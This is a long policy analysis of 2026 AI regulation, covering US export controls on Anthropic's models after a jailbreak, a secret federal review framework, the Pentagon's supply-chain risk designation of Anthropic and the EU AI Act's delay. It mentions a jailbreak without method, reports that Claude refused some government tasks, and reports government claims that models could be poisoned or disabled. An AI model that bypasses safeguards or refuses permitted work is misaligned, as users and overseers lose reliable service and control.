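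Export controls normally govern goods, software and technical information that leave the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would usually need. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

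When somebody in Paris uses Fable, the model stays on servers in the United States. The Commerce Department therefore had to treat access to the model as an export. Its letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals in the United States. The second provision relies on the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

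The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions that Commerce cited. The first (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) covers military-intelligence use by users from a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The ban also applied to Canadians and Swedes, which makes this provision an odd basis for it, and the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

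Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The department lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of major American firms and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees too. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners. Fable remained unavailable. On June 30, after Anthropic had added new safeguards, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result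 a "fragile truce."

### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

The dispute began when a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak in Fable, meaning a way to get the model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House. Amazon had little reason to be hostile to Anthropic, since it is a major investor in the company and supplies it with computing power.

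Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. According to Sacks, the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable. He presented the export order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

According to Anthropic, the tester found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. The government knew about these before Fable's release, and they were also present in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic denied that such a finding justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

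Both sides agree that there was a jailbreak, but they disagree about how much it gave an attacker that other models did not. Testers could investigate this by trying the same tasks on Fable and GPT-5.5. Anthropic added safeguards before the ban ended, so there was something to fix, but a company that can't sell its main product will fix almost any problem the government names. Reddie adds that nobody knows how to build a model that is impossible to jailbreak, so a government that demanded perfect safeguards might have to do without useful models.

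Sacks's defence is reasonable in principle, because a government can prefer voluntary cooperation and still keep a compulsory power for emergencies. It succeeds here only if Anthropic really refused a fair request and officials were willing to treat another company the same way.

The evidence for the refusal that Rozenshtein could report three days after the letter was Sacks's own account. There were also signs of unequal treatment. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk. That suggests hostility, though officials who dislike a company can still be right about its product. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank severely critical of the administration,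 allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power either. On June 10, two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of the most advanced models and for a government power to block any that posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The letter offered very little such protection, since it was confidential, came on a Friday evening and was not based on any published standard.

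### Did the government break its promise?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks that American AI policy rests on two incompatible stories: that AI may escape human control, so governments should slow it down, and that the United States is racing China, so it should speed up. Writing for the Internet Governance Project (2026), Mueller argued that these stories came into conflict in June and July and that the administration wavered between them. He called Executive Order 14409 "schizophrenic" for praising light regulation in section 1 and setting up a review of models in section 3. He also accused the Commerce Department of doing "exactly what the EO promised not to do" on June 12.

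That last charge fails as a legal claim. The disclaimer covers only "this section," meaning section 3. It stops officials from claiming that section 3 lets them require licences, but it does not forbid them to require licences under another law. Section 5 preserves each department's existing legal authority. The export rules rest on a 2018 act of Congress, so Commerce did not need section 3 to send its letter. Section 5 also denies everyone the right to enforce the order in court, so Anthropic could not have sued for a breach of the order even if one had occurred. Axios also overstated the promise when it reported that the order "explicitly barred mandatory government licensing."

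The letter may still have been unlawful, for reasons unconnected with the order. Section 5 preserves only the powers that Commerce already has, and the Harvard Law Review essay raises doubts about whether the export rules reach this far. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Fable's users send it questions and get answers, but they do not see its source code or its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if those controls clearly applied already.

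Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If a rival can reproduce much of the model's ability this way, giving it access resembles transferring technology. The essay responds that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

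Mueller's charge is stronger if it concerns declared policy. An "is informed" letter literally imposes a licence requirement. Anyone who read sections 1 and 3 in early June would have expected officials to ask a developer for cooperation and, if it refused, to let it release the model anyway. According to Sacks, officials asked, the developer refused, and officials then compelled it. Either the policy had an unstated exception for emergencies or it changed within ten days.

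The broader account of colliding narratives fits the order less well than Mueller suggests. The order does not address AI escaping human control, and the benchmark measures only hacking. A government that wants to beat China also has reason to worry about who can use a powerful hacking tool, so the two aims overlap a good deal. They conflict mainly over how long testing takes, because an American model is not on sale while it is being tested, and over who decides when the testing is finished.

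### A ban on foreigners as a safety measure

If the danger was that a jailbroken Fable could help people attack computers, banning foreigners was a strange way to deal with it. Americans commit computer crimes too, and in section 4 of the June 2 order Trump told the Attorney General to prosecute anyone who uses AI to do so. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have fully complied with the letter and still left the flawed model available to American criminals. The ban removed the danger only because Anthropic could not apply it to foreigners alone.

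This fits the definition of a goal-instrument mismatch unusually well, but there are two possible objections. Officials may have foreseen that Anthropic would have to shut the models down completely, in which case the mismatch existed only in the ban's wording. Or they may only have wanted to keep the tool away from foreign intelligence services, as the first cited provision suggests. A ban on foreign users makes more sense for that purpose, though shutting out close allies as well went much further than necessary.

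A narrower order would also have had problems. Rozenshtein considers a control on the model's weights alone, which would be the easiest to justify under export law. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so this control would not have affected them. But it would have applied to Anthropic employees who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and might have denied access to some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

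The letter also worked against section 2 of the June 2 order, which directs Homeland Security to help hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools. Security teams use capable models to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. According to Just Security, many allied governments were already relying on Mythos for this. Withdrawing the models from everyone took them away from defenders as well as attackers. This was an instrument conflict, at least until Lutnick's list of trusted partners restored access for some American defenders two weeks later.

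Critics more often point to a different conflict, over computer chips. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China, with the United States taking a quarter of the proceeds. The administration argued the sales would support American jobs and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny licences for such chips and began reviewing applications case by case. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the June order "baffling" from a government that was loosening chip controls on China while cutting off even its allies from Anthropic's models. If both policies were meant to keep advanced AI from China, they conflict, because a Chinese laboratory could use the chips to train a substitute for the model it was denied. But the administration's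 stated reason for the June order was a flaw in one product, and no laboratory could have trained a rival to Fable in the 18 days the controls lasted. The case for a conflict would be much stronger if Commerce had meant to restrict the models permanently.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's partial easing, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had planned to release the model to everyone at once, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

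This closely resembles the review described in section 3, but the framework did not exist yet, and the agencies had until August 1 to write it. OpenAI was cooperating with a request made under no published procedure, two weeks after a competitor had lost its two best products.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Its author, Adam Conner, is certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but it is inferred from one case. OpenAI described the request as part of continuing talks with the government, and might have agreed without any threat. OpenAI was also legally free to release GPT-5.6, which it would not have been under a true licensing law.

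If Conner is right, the compulsory order made the voluntary review more effective. The two instruments then support each other but contradict the promise of light regulation. A developer that fears an export ban has a good reason to volunteer for review, and the government gets much of the benefit of a licensing system without having to defend one in Congress or publish its criteria.

The administration said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using them. A coalition from the left and right asked the administration to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large companies had seen a preview, but open-source developers, who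 let others download their models, were largely left out.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records. In September the government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus learned very little from them (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The two sides also reached an agreement that month about further documents, but in early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce the key ones, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

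There is a decent argument for keeping the tests secret, so that developers can't prepare for them, but it doesn't apply to the rest of the framework. Knowing how the government chooses trusted partners wouldn't help anyone game a hacking test, and a small developer can hardly volunteer for a scheme it isn't allowed to read. Under section 3, the developer could ask officials whether its model was covered, but it couldn't check their answer.

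Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) raises the related objection that the NSA's director controls both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The NSA's role differs from the dual mandate of the old Atomic Energy Commission, because section 3 does not ask the NSA to promote AI companies. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. She accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost, so her remedy would make it harder to finish within the 30 days.

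### Pledges with deadlines

By autumn the administration was working on a second voluntary scheme. On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," a four-point plan built around independent audits and stronger internal controls. The title of Duball's report, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, suggests that the plan is not legally binding. The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

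The September accord set no deadlines. On December 3, members of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the signatories and agreed on deadlines with them. The White House now listed SpaceX as a signatory in place of xAI. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

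Unlike the framework, these promises are public, and outsiders will be able to check some of them within weeks. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor and meet every deadline it does have without the audit ever reaching a conclusion about whether its models are safe.

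Neither scheme limits the power that Commerce used in June. The accord has no legal force, and section 5 of the June 2 order leaves the department's export authority unchanged. A developer planning a release in December 2026 therefore had to consider a voluntary secret review, a non-binding public pledge, and an export order that Commerce could issue at any time.

### Lost days and predicted damage

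The effects that anyone could observe in 2026 were mostly delays.

| Model | Who went without it | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The American firms and agencies on Lutnick's list | June 12 | June 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | All users | June 12 | July 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone outside a small group of partners | June 26 | July 8 or later |

The partners on Lutnick's list waited 14 days for Mythos 5, and Fable's users waited 18 to 19 days. The public waited at least 12 days for GPT-5.6. These delays are changes in behaviour, the middle of the three levels of evidence, and there is little doubt about what caused them. Anthropic withdrew its models because of the letter, and OpenAI said it changed its launch because the government asked.

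The predictions were about a larger problem, the loss of foreign trust in American AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight." The research firm Gartner told companies to treat sudden government intervention as an operating risk.

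In a national security memorandum on June 5, the Trump administration insisted that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A week later it compelled Anthropic to cut off allied governments in much the same way. A country can consistently want a reliable supply for itself without guaranteeing one to others, but that is harder to reconcile with wanting the rest of the world to buy American AI.

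Complaints from politicians are not evidence of lost sales, however. The European Union published its plan to depend less on foreign technology in early June, before the letter, so the letter did not cause it. On July 16, China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large model that anyone can download. It was a strong alternative to American models, but it was released too soon after the June order for the order to have inspired its development. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. He also thought that no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. A White House spokesman responded to the criticism by saying that the administration was balancing innovation with security for America and its allies.

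The effect on investment is similarly untested. Rozenshtein thought a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and that controls on weights could drive away the foreign researchers the industry depends on. The ban was short, and the June 26 letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees.

It is also unclear whether the shutdown made anyone safer. That depends on whether Anthropic's or Sacks's account of the jailbreak is right. If Anthropic is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable on June 12 could have got the same help from GPT-5.5 that evening, and the shutdown mainly hurt people using Anthropic's models for legitimate work. If Sacks is right, the government kept a working cyber weapon out of circulation until Anthropic had repaired the safeguards.

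## The Pentagon's penalty on a supplier that kept limits on use

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the Pentagon had been trying to get rid of the older ones for three months. It had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. No American company had received that label before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

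### What the label is for

A supply-chain risk designation lets an official shut a supplier out of sensitive government technology on security grounds. Congress gave the Pentagon this power in 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for using the power named foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements."

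A second law, from 2018, gives a similar power to the heads of government agencies (41 U.S.C. § 4713). It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. The agency head must normally warn the supplier and hear its answer first, but can act at once if the danger is urgent. Tannenbaum, in *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues*, calls this the broader of the two powers.

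Under either law, the supplier loses its own contracts, and other companies can no longer use it as a subcontractor on the work concerned. Both laws require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used both laws against Anthropic on March 3, 2026.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The terms of use for the military always ruled out autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans, and for two years this caused no trouble. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Most of this history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

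In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

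Hegseth made the demand official policy on January 9, 2026, when he ordered staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." He then gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

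Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed four days later. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, called Anthropic a "hostile party" in a memo on March 2. On March 4 he emailed the company about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

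### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the designation under the 2010 law in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 for the company on almost every claim.

Lin read the 2010 law as aimed at covert attacks, and found that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier a saboteur. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that it could not, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government's lawyers dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, though they conceded that its technology was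 no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

That left distrust, which Lin attributed to Anthropic's public criticism. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for that criticism and had wrongly denied it a hearing beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, 2-1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" and "deny" in the 2018 law do not imply a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology trade association, quotes the majority as saying the risk lies in "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." In the opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas pointed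 out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing government tasks more than once. He added that a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce terms the Pentagon considers too restrictive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

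The two courts could both be right about the statutes, since only one statute requires an adversary, but their accounts of why Hegseth acted contradict each other. The majority, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it. The Pentagon even kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term.

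The February 24 ultimatum supports the majority on this point. Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it rejected the term, so a silent refusal would probably have had the same result. Lin's best evidence is Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Government lawyers also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract's terms. If so, signing would not have removed the danger.

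The evidence for the risk looks weak in either court. The best-documented refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The overseas dispute began when an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei told it that the company had no objection. A court that defers heavily to the military on security may still find the evidence sufficient.

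On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20. Morse expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Those three reversals are weak evidence unless we also know how many requests the court turned down.

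### Who should decide what the military does with a model

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters chose the president who appointed Hegseth, and Congress writes the laws that bind both men, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of its product.

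The Pentagon does depend on Anthropic. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits, and no commander wants an operation to wait on a phone call to a supplier. The Pentagon also cannot look inside a model to see what its maker has trained it to refuse. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box."

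This is a good argument for buying from another supplier. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and Lin's ruling left him free to use them. The designation went further by keeping Anthropic out of other companies' military work. The government told Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers would not have covered Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. She replied that Michael had not raised this problem in his memo, and that ordinary rules also restrict subcontracting with firms the government has barred.

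The designation under the 2010 law left open an obvious route for sabotage. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal update for contractors, the Justice Department told the California court that a contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. If Anthropic were poisoning its models, it could easily compromise the system through that software. The department said the Pentagon could forbid this use too, but not through the designation. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is just as odd, because it would mean forcing a suspected saboteur to supply the military.

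Both threats make more sense as ways to get Claude without restrictions. The designation is therefore mismatched to the purpose of the 2010 law, but it fits fairly well with Hegseth's January policy that no supplier should limit lawful use.

Critics say the penalty makes safety limits expensive for every supplier, while the Pentagon still claims to want responsible AI. The claim about expense is plausible. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years by refusing the Pentagon's term. It estimated that all the government's measures would cost it "multiple billions" in 2026 alone, at least ten times the value of that agreement. The civil liberties group EFF puts the loss lower, at hundreds of millions, but argues that either way the government had told other companies what to expect if they refused.

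The second part depends on what "responsible" means, and Hegseth had already redefined it. His January 9 memo has a section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'," and the heading continues, "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." There he ordered that "any lawful use" wording be added to "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department). Under this policy, a supplier cannot restrict use beyond what the law does. The policy may seem reckless, but Hegseth announced it almost eight weeks before the designation, and the designation is consistent with it.

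Some conflict remains, because a hard-nosed buyer needs to know when a weapon is unreliable. Amodei's objection to autonomous killing was partly a warning that Claude would make mistakes. A supplier can give that warning without writing it into a contract. If the D.C. Circuit is right about Hegseth's motive, the Pentagon punished only the restriction and suppliers can still warn it about flaws, but they have reason to keep quiet about them if Lin is right.

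### What suppliers and agencies did next

The penalty had not made Anthropic drop either limit by May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If any rivals accepted "any lawful use" terms afterwards, the designation may not have been the reason. Hegseth had already required that wording in a January memo, and he told Amodei on February 24 that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon became public within hours of the break on February 27, days before the formal designation. It reportedly included a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked note to staff. OpenAI may have known of the threat to Anthropic, but an agreement announced that quickly was probably under discussion already.

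Lin reviewed a good deal of evidence about the damage but named no supplier that had dropped a limit. A group of 38 people working at major AI companies warned her that the government's actions would chill professional debate. Their prediction would be hard to check, because a company can quietly decide against a safety limit without outsiders knowing.

Contractors reacted more visibly. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, but neither designation covered that agency, so Trump's order to all agencies, or fear, more likely caused the switch. The other losses are also hard to attribute to the designations, because Hegseth's unlawful ban on all dealings with Anthropic could have caused them. Law360's *What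 Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that after the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely.

The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring. That growth is weak evidence of what the designation would do if it were fully in force, because from March 26 Lin had suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law.

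Military use of Claude did not stop in March. Hegseth allowed up to six months for the change, and on March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. That is a long time to keep using products considered too dangerous to give their maker a hearing first, though removing working software during a conflict has its own risks. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

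It is unclear how much of Claude was still running on military systems after September 1. But the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around mid-April, according to press reports that Lin cited. An agency that believed Anthropic might poison its models would have been unlikely to start using a new one, though the NSA may have had good reason to want an exception for a model so skilled at finding security flaws.

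## The European Union: a risk law and its postponement

While American officials improvised with voluntary reviews and export letters, the European Union already had a binding law on AI. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its rules were to take effect in stages. In July 2026, six days before the main rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect, an amending law postponed them by 16 months.

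### Two aims and several classes of risk

*Article 1* (European Commission) gives the Act two main aims. It should "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. These aims can coexist, since people may be more willing to use AI they trust. They conflict when protection makes a product more expensive or delays its release.

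The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. It treats a system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, or if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or the work of courts. It sets a lighter requirement for chatbots and deepfakes, which is to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

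The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, has the most obligations. It must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, and allow for human oversight. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. An outside body does some of these checks, but for most of the listed purposes providers check their own systems.

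Separate rules require providers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the content used in training. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

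### Duties that waited for standards

The Act uses words like "appropriate" that are too vague for an engineer to build to, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming its system meets the requirements the standard covers. In its request for the standards, the Commission confirmed that this applies to Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main technical duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard has this effect only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

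Following a standard is voluntary, so a company can still sell its system without one. But it must then decide for itself what "appropriate" means, and the authorities may disagree. Makers of some regulated products may certify a product themselves only if they have applied standards or similar official specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements. Otherwise they need an outside assessor. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 organisations developing AI in Europe, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

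The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, 14 months before the EU published the finished Act, and wanted them by April 2025. In the second quarter of 2025 it moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start. Even if the standards bodies had met the new deadline, companies would have had no time to redesign anything.

Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and an already tight schedule. The committee was also one of the largest and most diverse in memory, which slowed consensus, and parts of the Act had no counterpart in existing international work. Most of this was foreseeable when the Commission set its first deadline.

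In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards by skipping the final vote and publishing a draft if it did well at the consultation stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the consultation would be dealt with in the next version. A first version could therefore be published with known objections unanswered.

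The first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that a provider must have. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to July 12, 2026, and its legal effect to October 14. On the original timetable, companies would have faced the high-risk duties on August 2 with only this standard, adopted three weeks earlier and without legal effect for another ten weeks. It covers how a company organises its checks but doesn't specify how accurate a hiring system has to be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite of standards.

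Member governments were late as well. Each was supposed to tell the Commission by August 2, 2025 which office would be its single point of contact for enforcement. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the journalist 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

The legislators designed the high-risk duties to work together with standards and national authorities, most of which were missing in August 2026. This failure of planning and capacity does not make the rules a goal-instrument mismatch, and it is weak evidence of whether the duties will protect anyone once the missing parts exist.

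### What the Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would begin once standards or other support became available, with two fixed dates as an outer limit. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to keep only the fixed dates. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives July 27 as the day the changes took effect.

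| Rules | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed purposes, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
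| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), as adopted, also narrows several duties. Companies must now only take measures to help their staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that they know enough. An AI component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. Regulation of AI in machinery moves almost entirely from the Act to the EU's machinery rules, which the Commission must amend by August 2028 to give consistent protection.

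Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) identifies eight changes for companies to prioritise, some of which make the law stricter. These include the new ban on sexual images and wider powers for the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. The Omnibus also lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. This eases the conflict between checking for bias and holding as little data as possible by relaxing the second goal slightly, under tight conditions.

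### Retreat or repair

Critics call the Omnibus a retreat, made under pressure to help European companies compete. Some of its contents support this view, because the lack of finished standards does not explain the lower fines or the weaker duty to train staff. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page describes the proposal's purpose as keeping the rules "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly."

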